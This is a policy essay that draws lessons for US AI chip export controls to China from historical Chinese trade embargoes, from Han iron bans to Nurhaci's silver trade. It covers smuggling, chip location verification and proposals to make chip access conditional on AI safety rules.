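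Sima Qian does not list what the merchants sold, so the case is better evidence of how harshly the court punished illegal trade than of how much iron crossed the border. The Xiongnu could also make their own iron, at Khustyn Bulag and elsewhere. *The innovation of iron and the Xiongnu* (Brosseder, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) reports the excavation of five smelting furnaces at Baga Nariin Am, also in central Mongolia, and a magnetic survey that identified 26 more. It concludes that the site was a significant smelting centre.

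### The ban on Nanyue and the war that followed

The southern kingdom of Nanyue relied much more on Han iron. Its people farmed around present-day Guangzhou. Its ruler, Zhao Tuo, was a former Qin general whom the first Han emperor recognised as king in 196 BCE. *Provision of iron objects in the southern borderlands of the Han Empire* (Lam, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a region with plenty of ore but little iron industry. Archaeologists have found no cast-iron foundry in any of its main centres. A list from the tomb of a Nanyue official includes iron tools from Dongyang, a place probably in present-day Anhui, hundreds of kilometres to the north.

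In 184 BCE Empress Lü, who then ruled the Han, banned iron sales to Nanyue. *ĐVSKTT NK 2*, a translated chapter of the Vietnamese chronicle *Complete Book of the Historical Records of Đại Việt*, includes a letter in which Zhao Tuo repeats her order. Han subjects were not to sell him metal, iron or farm tools. They could sell him horses, cattle and sheep, but only males.

Zhao Tuo wrote that he had sent three officials to the Han court to confess his faults, and that none of them came back. He also heard a rumour that the Han had destroyed his parents' graves and executed his brothers. He blamed the king of Changsha, a Han vassal on his border, for turning the empress against him. In 183 BCE he declared himself emperor and attacked Changsha. The Han sent an army two years later, but many of the soldiers fell ill in the heat and the commanders called off the campaign. Meanwhile, Zhao Tuo used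 gifts and the threat of force to bring two neighbouring peoples under his authority.

Emperor Wen ended the quarrel in 179 BCE, soon after he came to the throne. He had Zhao Tuo's family graves repaired, gave Zhao's brothers honours, sent him a hundred robes and dismissed a general whom Zhao disliked. In return Zhao sent jade, ten rhinoceros horns and two peacocks. He also stopped calling himself emperor in his dealings with the Han, though he went on using the title at home.

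Lam and colleagues read the attack on Changsha as revenge for the ban. But Zhao Tuo had other grievances, and he wrote his letter to excuse a war he had already fought. We can more safely conclude that cutting off a dependent buyer did not make him obey. He had tried to find out what the court wanted and received no answer, so he had nothing to gain from better conduct. He made peace after the Han offered concessions.

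### Iron pots

The Ming dynasty had a harder problem with the Mongols, who wanted iron pots for cooking. Officials feared that Mongol smiths would melt the pots down to make arrowheads and blades.

Chinese founders made pots from cast iron, which contains about 4% carbon. The carbon makes the metal easy to pour into a mould but too brittle to hammer into shape. To make a blade from a pot, a smith first had to burn off much of the carbon in a hearth. He could also cast arrowheads, but he needed a furnace hot enough to melt the pot. Both methods used scarce fuel and wasted some of the metal, so pots were a poor but usable source of weapons.

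When the Ming opened markets to Altan Khan in 1571, some officials wanted to exclude iron pots. Others argued that the Mongols needed them and would never stop asking. Some suggested selling a kind of pot from Guangdong whose iron was supposedly too poor to forge, or trading new pots only for broken ones. The first proposal would have limited the quality of the iron the Mongols received, and the second its quantity. American officials have tried both kinds of limit on chips.

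### Smuggling then and now

Rules about pots had little effect if soldiers at the border sold iron themselves. Tseng quotes Su Zhigao, a Ming official who died in 1569, complaining that watchtower guards traded the Mongols axes for fur coats, iron for shoulders of mutton, and flints for lambskins. An axe was more useful to a Mongol smith than a pot, because the axe's iron was already in a form he could forge.

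Su does not say how much iron the guards sold, but he lists meat and warm clothes among the things they got for it, which suggests why they sold it. The court relied on these same guards to stop the trade. Tseng thinks smuggling was probably common in these years, when the court refused Altan legal trade.

Chip smuggling is a much larger business. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip and its share of the server used 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips, more than BIS had approved for export by May 2026. Even if the true figure were half that, smugglers would have brought in far more chips than reached mainland China through licensed sales.

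A ban also makes smuggling more profitable, because buyers will pay more for what they cannot get legally. Harsher penalties can offset this only if officials catch enough smugglers. The Han threatened merchants with death, but by Sima Qian's count hundreds still sold contraband in the capital. Some of them may not have known the law.

### Limiting quality and limiting quantity

A buyer's total computing power is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by the performance of each. A quality limit caps the performance of each chip, while a quantity limit caps the total. If a supplier allows only chips half as fast but sells three times as many, the buyer gets 50% more computing power.

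Quality limits are an old idea. The *Hanshu* records that in 146 BCE a senior minister asked the emperor to ban taking horses through the passes if they stood taller than 5.9 *chi* (about 1.36 metres) and their teeth were not yet worn flat. An official with a measuring stick could apply this rule in a minute. The minister was probably more worried about rival kingdoms inside the empire than about the Xiongnu, who already had better horses.

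The early American chip controls also mainly limited quality, so Chinese companies could buy more of the slower chips. The limits missed some kinds of performance because officials had worried mostly about training. Nvidia's H20 could still be sold. It did far fewer calculations per second than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which made it good at running finished models.

Days after President Trump approved H200 sales to China, Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that "which chips China can buy matters far less than how many". Developers train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and they need more to serve customers and test new methods. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research.

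Phillips-Robins cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China would buy more than two million H200-class chips in a year if sales were unrestricted. The American lead in installed AI compute would then fall from more than ten times China's total to between 1.2 and 5 times. If Washington approved only a couple of hundred thousand chips, the United States would probably keep a large lead. Many of those chips would also replace ones that Chinese developers would have smuggled in or rented abroad.

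The range from 1.2 to 5 is wide because nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. The forecast assumed that Chinese companies could import what they wanted, but Beijing did not let them. BIS approved several times more chips than Phillips-Robins thought safe, but too few reached mainland China to test his warning properly.

Quality still matters when something else limits the number of chips, because slower chips need more space, electricity and cable to do the same work. China's large electricity supply makes this less of an obstacle there than elsewhere, which strengthens the case for counting total compute.

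But a quality limit is easier to enforce. Officials can learn what every chip of a given model can do by having a laboratory test a few samples, whereas to enforce a quantity limit they must count all the chips that a country receives. The January 2026 rule uses both kinds of limit, but its quantity limit does not count smuggled or Chinese-made chips. That limit also applies to each product separately, so the total that China may buy grows whenever another chip qualifies.

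### Consumption, weapons and capital

The case for limiting quantity depends on whether compute is most like a consumption good, a weapon or capital. People use up consumption goods, such as grain, and then need more. Weapons last longer and make their owner more dangerous, but they don't produce more weapons. Capital helps its owner produce other things, which may include more capital.

| Good | What it did for the buyer | What it could help to produce |
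|---|---|---|
| Grain and alcohol | Fed people and supplied feasts | Little, once people had consumed it |
| Silk | Clothed nobles and rewarded followers | Loyalty, for as long as the gifts continued |
| Iron | Made pots, tools and weapons | Crops, if farmers used it for tools |
| Breeding animals | Provided food and labour | More animals |
| Compute | Trains and runs AI models | Better models, revenue and research |

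The categories overlap. Grain could feed an army on campaign, and a chanyu could increase his power by using silk to buy a chief's loyalty.

Empress Lü's order of 184 BCE allowed Han merchants to sell Zhao Tuo only male animals. A bull could pull a plough or feed a household, but he could not build up a herd from bulls alone, so he would have to keep buying. Renting out compute similarly gives customers the use of chips while keeping them dependent on the seller.

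Suppose a supplier sells ten units of a good at the end of each year for five years. If the buyer consumes each delivery before the next arrives, it has ten units at the end. If the good lasts but earns nothing, the buyer has 50. If each unit earns 20% a year and the buyer spends the earnings on more of the same good, it has

10 × (1.2⁵ − 1) / 0.2 = 74.4 units.

The supplier can then refuse to sell the next ten, but it cannot take back the 74. A sale of capital can therefore both create leverage and reduce it, because the buyer wants the next delivery but has become better able to manage without it.

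Phillips-Robins describes this kind of growth for AI, in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in more revenue, which pays for more research. Any of these steps can fail. A company may use its chips on a poor model or sell a good one too cheaply to profit, and it can reinvest in compute only if someone will sell it chips. OpenAI's heavy use of compute for research is good evidence that leading developers treat chips as capital, but it does not show how large the return is.

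The supplier therefore has to weigh the good conduct it expects to gain from selling against the extra strength the buyer will keep if the relationship ends. A seller of silk could mostly ignore this comparison. If the buyer promises not to use the chips for military purposes, the harm from a few violations could outweigh the benefit of years of compliance.

### Nurhaci's ginseng, furs and silver

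The closest historical case is the rise of the Jurchen leader Nurhaci, whose family later ruled China as the Qing dynasty. Trade with the Ming gave him silver, which he could spend on whatever would make him stronger. *The Economy of Empire Building* (Sun 2018), an Oxford thesis, traces his progress from 1583, when Ming troops killed his father and grandfather by mistake. The Ming court compensated him with 30 horses and 30 trading permits. That year he attacked a rival's town with about a hundred men and thirteen suits of armour.

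Nurhaci defeated the neighbouring Jurchen groups one after another and took control of their trade. Sun dates his monopoly of wild ginseng, a root the Chinese prized as medicine, to 1593, and his monopoly of sable fur to 1611. Fur was the smaller business by far. Tax records from 1582 and 1583 imply sales of 4,600 sables, worth about 3,450 taels of silver a year.

Ginseng may have earned a hundred times as much. Sun relies on Di Cosmo's estimate that it brought in 16.65 tonnes of silver, or about 446,000 taels, but describes this as one year's income in one place and two years' income in another. Depending on which is correct, annual income from ginseng equalled either a quarter or an eighth of the silver that China imported each year.

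The price behind that estimate may also be too high. Di Cosmo assumed nine taels for a *jin* of ginseng, about 600 grams. But in a list of court orders that Sun quotes, Ming officials offered the border markets only two. At that price, the same amount of ginseng would have earned about 99,000 taels. That was still a large sum for a leader who had begun with thirteen suits of armour, and nearly as much silver as the Song first agreed to pay the Liao each year. The court may have been forcing the price down, so the true income probably lay between the two estimates.

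In 1607 the Ming, the Jurchens' main customer, closed the markets in Liaodong to make them lower their prices. Fresh ginseng rots, so sellers who had to wait for a buyer could lose their stock. According to the Qing court's annals, Nurhaci's remedy was to boil and dry the roots so that they would keep. In the 1610s the Ming closed markets again, this time to punish him for attacking the Yehe, a Jurchen group under its protection.

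These closures did not restrain him for long. In 1616 he declared himself khan of a new state, the Jin. In 1618 he published seven grievances against the Ming, and Sun reads two of them as complaints about the closed markets. The next day he marched on Fushun, a garrison town with a large market. Some of his soldiers entered the town disguised as merchants while the market was open, and his army captured 9,000 horses and 7,000 pieces of armour. In 1619, with some 60,000 men, he defeated a Ming army of about 100,000 at Sarhu.

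### The crisis after the break

The war ended Nurhaci's trade with the Ming, and his new state soon ran short of food and cloth. Mongols who had joined him added to the demand for grain. His mountainous territory had little farmland, and many of his farmers were away fighting. He still had silver, but there were too few goods to buy with it. By 1627 about ten litres of rice cost eight taels, up from one; a good horse cost 300, up from ten; and a length of patterned cloth cost 200, up from four or five.

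This shows how much the Jurchens had depended on the Ming. Silver had helped Nurhaci build an army because he could buy things with it, and it lost most of its value when people stopped selling to him.

The shortages did not make the Jurchens submit. Nurhaci asked Korea to trade with him, but its king feared the Ming and refused. In 1623 Nurhaci agreed on exchange rates with the Qalqa Mongols, who supplied sheep for cloth, but this trade soon ended. He died in 1626, and the next year his son Hong Taiji invaded Korea, seized grain and forced the Koreans to open markets. In the following years Hong Taiji brought more Mongol groups under his control and traded with Ming garrisons along the Great Wall, so Chinese goods reached him again.

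Historians disagree about how close the Jurchens came to collapse. Gertraude Roth Li, who studied Jurchen records up to 1636, thought that their economy and army were close to collapse and that only luck saved them. Sun argues that their invasion of Korea in 1627 relieved the worst of the crisis. On either view, the Ming caused the Jurchens years of hardship by cutting off trade but did not get them to behave better.

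### What trade explains about the Manchu conquest

Trade explains how Nurhaci could afford to unite the Jurchens and challenge the Ming, but not why he succeeded when other Jurchen leaders had failed. The Haixi Jurchens to the north controlled Kaiyuan, the region's main market, and had been stronger than he was. Nurhaci also won much of his trade by war, capturing the land where ginseng and sables were found and using the income to fight for more.

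Trade with the Ming explains even less about the fall of China in 1644. Sun points out that Nurhaci's savings could not have paid for the next seventeen or eighteen years of expansion. The Ming also faced a silver shortage, corruption and peasant revolts, and it might have fallen even if it had never bought any ginseng, though perhaps to somebody else. A Chinese rebel army had already taken Beijing when a Ming general let the Manchus, as the Jurchens now called themselves, through the Great Wall.

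Another difference between Nurhaci's silver and chips is that he earned the silver by selling luxuries to the Ming, whereas Chinese companies pay American ones for compute. His income is more like the money that Nvidia and the US government earn from chip sales. Chips resemble the silver only in that both can support growth the supplier does not control. Nurhaci's case is good evidence that trade can strengthen a future enemy, but weaker evidence that a particular quantity of chips would.

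### When a ban strengthens the buyer

Refusing to sell can also make a rival stronger, because the rival's own producers then get the customers they need to improve. Phillips-Robins reports that the Trump administration made this argument for selling the H200.

There is some historical evidence that losing trade can make a buyer stronger. Sun argues that the loss of the Ming market pushed the Jurchens to replace one large trading partner with several, and that this left their state stronger. Nanyue is a counterexample. It had iron ore, and the ban of 184 BCE gave it a strong reason to make its own iron, but archaeologists have found no sign that a large industry followed. The ban may not have lasted long enough. A ban can also protect an industry only if the buyer is able to build one, and a blast furnace needed skilled workers, fuel and good transport, all of which were scarce in the south.

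The result also depends on how much faster home producers grow without competition. In this invented example, they start by producing 100 units a year. With open trade, their output grows by 30% a year and the buyer also imports 150 units a year. A ban stops the imports.

| Units added each year | Open trade | Ban, home growth of 60% | Ban, home growth of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 280 | 160 | 140 |
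| Year 2 | 319 | 256 | 196 |
| Year 3 | 370 | 410 | 274 |
| Year 4 | 436 | 655 | 384 |
| Four-year total | 1,404 | 1,481 | 995 |

If the ban doubles home growth to 60%, by the fourth year the buyer has received more units in total than it would have with open trade. If growth rises only to 40%, this takes seven years. A supplier might accept either outcome if it thought the next few years mattered most, as many people in AI do.

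The slower case probably fits Chinese chips better at present, because Huawei is short of memory and advanced chip-making machines, not of customers. Phillips-Robins also doubts that chip sales to China would weaken Huawei much, since Beijing can require companies to keep buying Chinese chips and use foreign ones only to fill the gaps.

He thinks taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter limits on those machines, and suggests banning all sales to China of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, the older kind that SMIC uses. But the Dutch company ASML makes them, so Washington would have to persuade the Netherlands to give up the sales. That is harder to ask of an ally while the United States is approving chip sales to the same customers.

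## What conduct can be demanded, checked and enforced

Limits on the quality or quantity of chips restrict what a buyer owns. Some researchers would also tie sales to what the buyer does with AI, especially whether it tests dangerous systems before using them. Chinese courts usually asked their neighbours for something simpler, an end to raids, and often failed to get it.

Their experience suggests four requirements for such a bargain. The supplier must be able to detect breaches, and the buyer's ruler must control the people who could commit them. The supplier must also keep its word and restrain its own side. The buyer must not gain more by breaking the terms than it would lose.

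### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a pact that borrows from the international control of nuclear energy, under which countries get help with nuclear power and let inspectors check that they are not making weapons. Members would commit to regulating their own developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to prevent catastrophes such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. They would also commit to sharing the benefits of AI with poorer members, for instance through cash or cheap access to models or computing capacity. Finally, they would keep advanced chips, cloud computing and high-risk models away from countries that stayed outside the pact or broke its rules.

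O'Keefe sees the shared benefits partly as a reward for accepting regulation. He warns against giving a member anything it could keep after leaving, such as chips or a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). By that standard, access to a finished model is a safer reward than hardware, because the supplier can cut off access the same day.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes chips as the main reward for enforcing AI safety standards. An international agency would set the standards and check whether each country enforced them. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that had passed this check. A country that failed could try again later. The export rule copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows exports of nuclear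 material only to countries that accept international safeguards.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, but he argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. When he wrote in September 2024, China had no legal way to buy the most advanced chips. Washington has since offered China the H200 on easier terms than he proposed, which makes his offer less attractive.

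A more modest idea is to make licences easier to get for chips with built-in safeguards. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that BIS currently has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smugglers divert more chips. If chips had built-in location checks, BIS could approve more of them. This assumes that the checks are reliable, and they would not stop a developer from training an unsafe model in a licensed data centre.

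### What American licences ask for now

| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement | US licences for China, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms | The members | The members, through an agency | Washington |
| Safety rules for AI developers | Required | Required | None |
| Who checks | An international body and fellow members | An international agency | BIS, and a US laboratory that tests the chips |
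| Penalty for a breach | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | No more advanced chips until the country complies | BIS can revoke or refuse licences |

The American terms mostly concern who gets the chips, how many they get and what the US government receives. President Trump promised sales only to "approved customers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS then capped the volume and required exporters to show that buyers screen their own customers. Trump imposed the 25% tariff the day after BIS released the rule (Mayer Brown, 2026).

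None of these terms requires a buyer to test its models, guard them against misuse or report a large training run. "Security" in the rule means keeping unauthorised people away from the chips. The ban on military users comes closest to a rule about conduct, but it mainly identifies forbidden customers.

BIS approved 75,000 H200-class chips for Alibaba. Belfield writes that 10²⁶ calculations has become a standard threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. If Alibaba received all the chips and ran them at 40% of their top speed, it would reach that threshold in about 39 days. Belfield's scheme would require the company to notify a regulator before it began such a run, but its American licence would not.

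The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, set conditions mainly to protect data centres and model weights from theft and diversion, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes it more broadly as giving access to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before most of it applied.

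Washington may have left safety terms out of its licences because it could not have enforced them. Asking for safety tests would also have been awkward, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order that American developers report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations.

### Seeing a breach

Raids were easy to detect because villagers reported their stolen animals. The court's main difficulty was finding out who had ordered the attack. With chips, outsiders may not even learn that a breach has happened.

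In the inequality (p − q) × D > C, p is the chance that supply stops after a breach and q the chance that it stops despite good conduct. Suppose the supplier acts only when it gets an alarm. If d is the chance of an alarm after a breach, f the chance of a false one, and s the chance that the supplier acts on it, then

p − q = s × (d − f).

The numbers here are invented. Let d be 80% and f be 2% for a smuggled chip, let d be 15% and f be 5% for a secret military training run, and let s be 90% for both. Then p − q is about 0.70 for smuggling and 0.09 for the training run, so the same threat is nearly eight times as strong against smuggling, which the supplier is more likely to detect. A buyer who would lose 100 from a cut-off should accept a ban on smuggling if it would lose up to 70 by complying, but a ban on secret military training only if it would lose less than 9.

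### How a location check works

The most practical way to find a smuggled chip is to time its answers. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, which proves which chip is answering. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds in total, the chip is at most

100 × t kilometres away.

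Suppose the licence is for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is across the strait in Singapore. A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A quick reply to the server is good evidence that the chip is close, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may be busy or the operator may have delayed the reply. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine near the server. It also doesn't show whether the person using the chip is in Johor or logged in from Beijing.

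*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that developers could add this kind of check through software alone, fairly cheaply and soon.

Jacob Feldgoise and two other researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to check where AI chips are (interview in Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). They considered physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or timed signal. Only physical inspections and timed signals met their standards for accuracy, security and repeated use. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. But this result depends on guesses about how many chips smugglers divert, which nobody knows. One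 estimate Tavenner cites is over 450,000 in 2024 and 2025.

Inspections are still useful, especially after a suspicious reply. An inspector does not need to see every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing and the inspector checks *k* at random against a list of serial numbers, the chance of finding a gap is

1 − 0.95^k.

With 60 chips, that is about 95%. The calculation fails if the operator knows the inspection date in advance and can borrow chips to fill the racks.

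### Checking what a chip is used for

Regulators would need different tools to find an unsafe training run. Belfield describes one in which an auditor sends difficult problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with work its owner has not declared. Computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips keep occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would check whether it matched the snapshots.

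These methods could show that a large training run took place and perhaps whether the developer described it honestly. They would be much less useful for judging the run's purpose. A model that plans deliveries can also plan military supplies, and an army can use a model that a company trained for civilian customers.

O'Keefe admits nobody knows whether such monitoring can work at an acceptable cost, or whether the hardware would withstand a government determined to defeat it. Location checks were close to use in late 2026, but no export licence relied on a proven way to verify what a chip had computed. The nuclear precedent suggests that developing one could take a long time. According to Belfield, the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

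Regulators might also watch the wrong training runs. Belfield's scheme relies on frontier AI needing enormous, visible data centres, and he says the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that need. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers are already adapting their algorithms to work around chip shortages. Small models may also be valuable without the most advanced hardware. Regulators could lower their threshold, but they would then have many more companies to inspect.

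### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would have required exporters to add security mechanisms to advanced chips and report signs of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether someone has diverted an exported chip. The department would choose the mechanism, and its options include on-site audits and timed signals. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training,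 but the point that a company expecting an audit could borrow chips to pass it is sound.

The chip industry disagreed about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had said in technical discussions that they could do such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsored the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, CSET and IAPS reached a similar view without relying on Nvidia's private remarks.

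By early December negotiators were considering the bill for the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticises this route for limiting debate on the idea. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the act passes with its one-year deadline, the checks might not begin until late 2027. They would apply to chips that companies export or transfer, so they would probably not cover chips that had already arrived and stayed where they were.

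BIS would also need staff to investigate the alarms. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. In the formula above, a supplier that cannot investigate has a low s, however good its technology.

### Can the buyer's ruler keep the bargain?

A chanyu could sincerely promise peace, but some of his chiefs might still raid. Altan Khan told the Ming that he could not stop hungry people from stealing. Beijing has far more control over its large technology companies than these rulers had over their followers, and its regulators kept most of the approved H200s out of mainland China even though the companies wanted them.

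Smaller buyers are harder to control. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research group C4ADS, traces restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It found that the chips probably reach China by several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A university that buys a few servers from a reseller does not need its government's permission in the way that ByteDance does.

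But Chinese officials had little reason to stop these purchases, because the restrictions were American and China gained from the chips. We therefore can't tell from the smuggling how well Beijing could enforce a deal it had accepted. It could start by telling public universities to stop buying these chips and by publishing their purchase orders.

The government that signed the agreement would probably be the one to break its limits on military use. Strict control over companies would then make cheating easier, because officials could order them to help and keep quiet. O'Keefe similarly thinks the safety rules in his pact would work best if private companies did most frontier development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own projects than someone else's.

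### Can the supplier keep its word?

A buyer has more reason to comply if it can predict what the supplier will do. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington changed its policy on the H20, the H200, affiliates of listed companies and remote access. Judging by the public record, it made these changes in response to tariff bargaining, lobbying, fears about future military use and gaps in its own rules, and none of them because a Chinese buyer had kept or broken the terms of a licence.

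If a Chinese company thinks there is a 40% chance that it will lose its supply no matter what it does, p − q cannot be more than 0.6, even if every breach leads to a cut-off.

Congress is trying to make the policy more stable. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and new limits on chip-making machines by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would make policy easier to predict, but it would also prevent the administration from offering Blackwells as a reward for good conduct. The Jiajing emperor's refusals were also predictable, and they gave Altan no reason to stop raiding.

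It has also become less clear who makes the policy. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule of November 2026. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Chinese negotiators who reached an understanding with BIS could not be sure that the agency would still be in charge when the time came to honour it.

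American companies have undermined the controls. McGuire cites a New York Times report on Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and very little money.

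Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that bought Nvidia's chips continued to supply Megaspeed. One earlier supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Companies could sell chips to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire calls the case "a massive compliance failure" regardless of what Nvidia knew. McGuire favours tighter controls, and investigators have not finished, so it is too early to say that Nvidia deliberately ignored the warning signs.

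The Ming had to ban its generals' raids on the Mongols to make the agreement of 1571 work. American firms that sell chips too freely help Chinese buyers, so they are less like those generals, who hurt the Mongols, than like the watchtower guards who sold them iron. Such sales weaken the threat of a cut-off, because the buyer expects to get some chips anyway. Washington's reversals instead weaken its promise to keep supplying a buyer who complies.

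### When a breach is worth more than the trade

The threat of a cut-off should deter a buyer from raiding if the trade it would lose is worth at least as much as the plunder. But if a developer could gain a lasting lead in AI by breaking an agreement, that lead might be worth far more than anything the supplier could offer.

Suppose access to chips is worth 10 a year and the buyer values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. Losing access for ever would then mean losing future benefits worth 90. The buyer thinks breaking the terms would give it a 10% chance of a lead worth 1,000. It cheats because the expected gain of 100 is larger than the loss.

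The supplier might respond by doubling the supply, so that access would be worth 20 a year and a buyer who was cut off would lose 180. But the extra chips would also improve the buyer's chance of winning the lead. If that chance rose to 20%, the expected gain from cheating would be 200, and the buyer would still cheat. Silk did not cause this problem, because sending a chanyu more of it did little to help him take the Han treasury.

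Nobody knows whether such a lasting lead is possible. If rivals could catch up within a year, the prize in the example might fall to 50, which would not be worth losing the trade even if the buyer were certain to win it. But the buyer's choice depends on what its leaders believe, and American officials who describe AI as a race that one country will win give them reason to believe the prize is large.

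Delivering chips in small batches or renting out compute can limit how much the buyer gains by cheating, but smaller deliveries also give the buyer less reason to accept difficult conditions.

| What the buyer must do | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who could break the promise | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the agreed site | Usually, with timed signals and inspections | Resellers, data-centre operators | Profit from resale |
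| Refuse banned customers | Sometimes, from customer records | Cloud companies | Rent |
| Avoid military use | Rarely | The government that signed | Possibly a large military advantage |
| Test models for dangers | Only if they know about the model | AI developers | Time in a race with competitors |

Supporters of safety conditions have an advantage the Han lacked. A chanyu who stopped a raid gave up plunder, but China would itself benefit if its developers tested their models for dangers, since an accident or a stolen model could harm China too. Belfield expects the tests to cost a small fraction of what a company spends on developing a model. That low cost makes a weak threat more useful, unless a delay of a few months could put the developer behind its competitors.

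### Allies and the countries in between

Most countries that want American chips are not rivals of the United States. The AI Diffusion rule divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes were largely shut out. More than a hundred countries in between could import chips up to a limit. A government in this group could double its limit by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with Washington's.

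The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. In May 2025 it announced plans for large data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In November the Commerce Department said it had approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each country's leading AI company, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had already said it would remove Huawei's equipment from its systems. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, supported such partnerships as long as their safeguards prevented the Gulf states from overtaking the United States, and it also wanted partnerships elsewhere (CNAS 2025).

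The nearest historical parallel is with weaker nomad leaders who wanted Chinese support against their rivals, such as Huhanye and Bi. Bi became chanyu of the southern Xiongnu in 48 CE, when the confederation split for a second time. The *Hou Hanshu*, the official history of the later Han, records that he submitted in 50 CE and received 25,000 *hu* of grain and 36,000 cattle and sheep. The Han sent an officer with fifty armed men to accompany him, help judge disputes and watch his movements. Each year Bi sent a son to the capital as a hostage, and the previous hostage came home.

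The Han could therefore see what Bi was doing, which it could rarely do with an independent chanyu. He in turn needed protection from the northern Xiongnu and had little hope of defeating the Han. The Gulf states are in a similar position in several respects:

- They cannot make frontier chips, and Huawei has few to sell them.
- American companies can run many of the data centres and report on who uses them.
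- They want American military protection as well as chips.
- They have little chance of overtaking the United States in AI on their own.

The comparison of the Gulf states with Bi is therefore stronger than the comparison of China with an independent chanyu. It is still inexact, because the Gulf states are rich, have plenty of energy and can offer large investments in return for chips, whereas Bi arrived with hungry followers. Washington has mostly asked them to protect the chips and keep China out, so their agreement does not show that they would also accept safety rules. Bi's submission also did not keep his people weak permanently. In 311 CE an army under a dynasty that claimed descent from the southern Xiongnu captured the Chinese capital, Luoyang, but too much had changed by then to put much of the blame on the help Bi received.

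Smaller states seem willing to join American-led arrangements. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) describes how Israel and Qatar joined the same technology framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and presents this as a diplomatic breakthrough. But signing a framework is easy, and submitting to regular inspections would be better evidence of their willingness.

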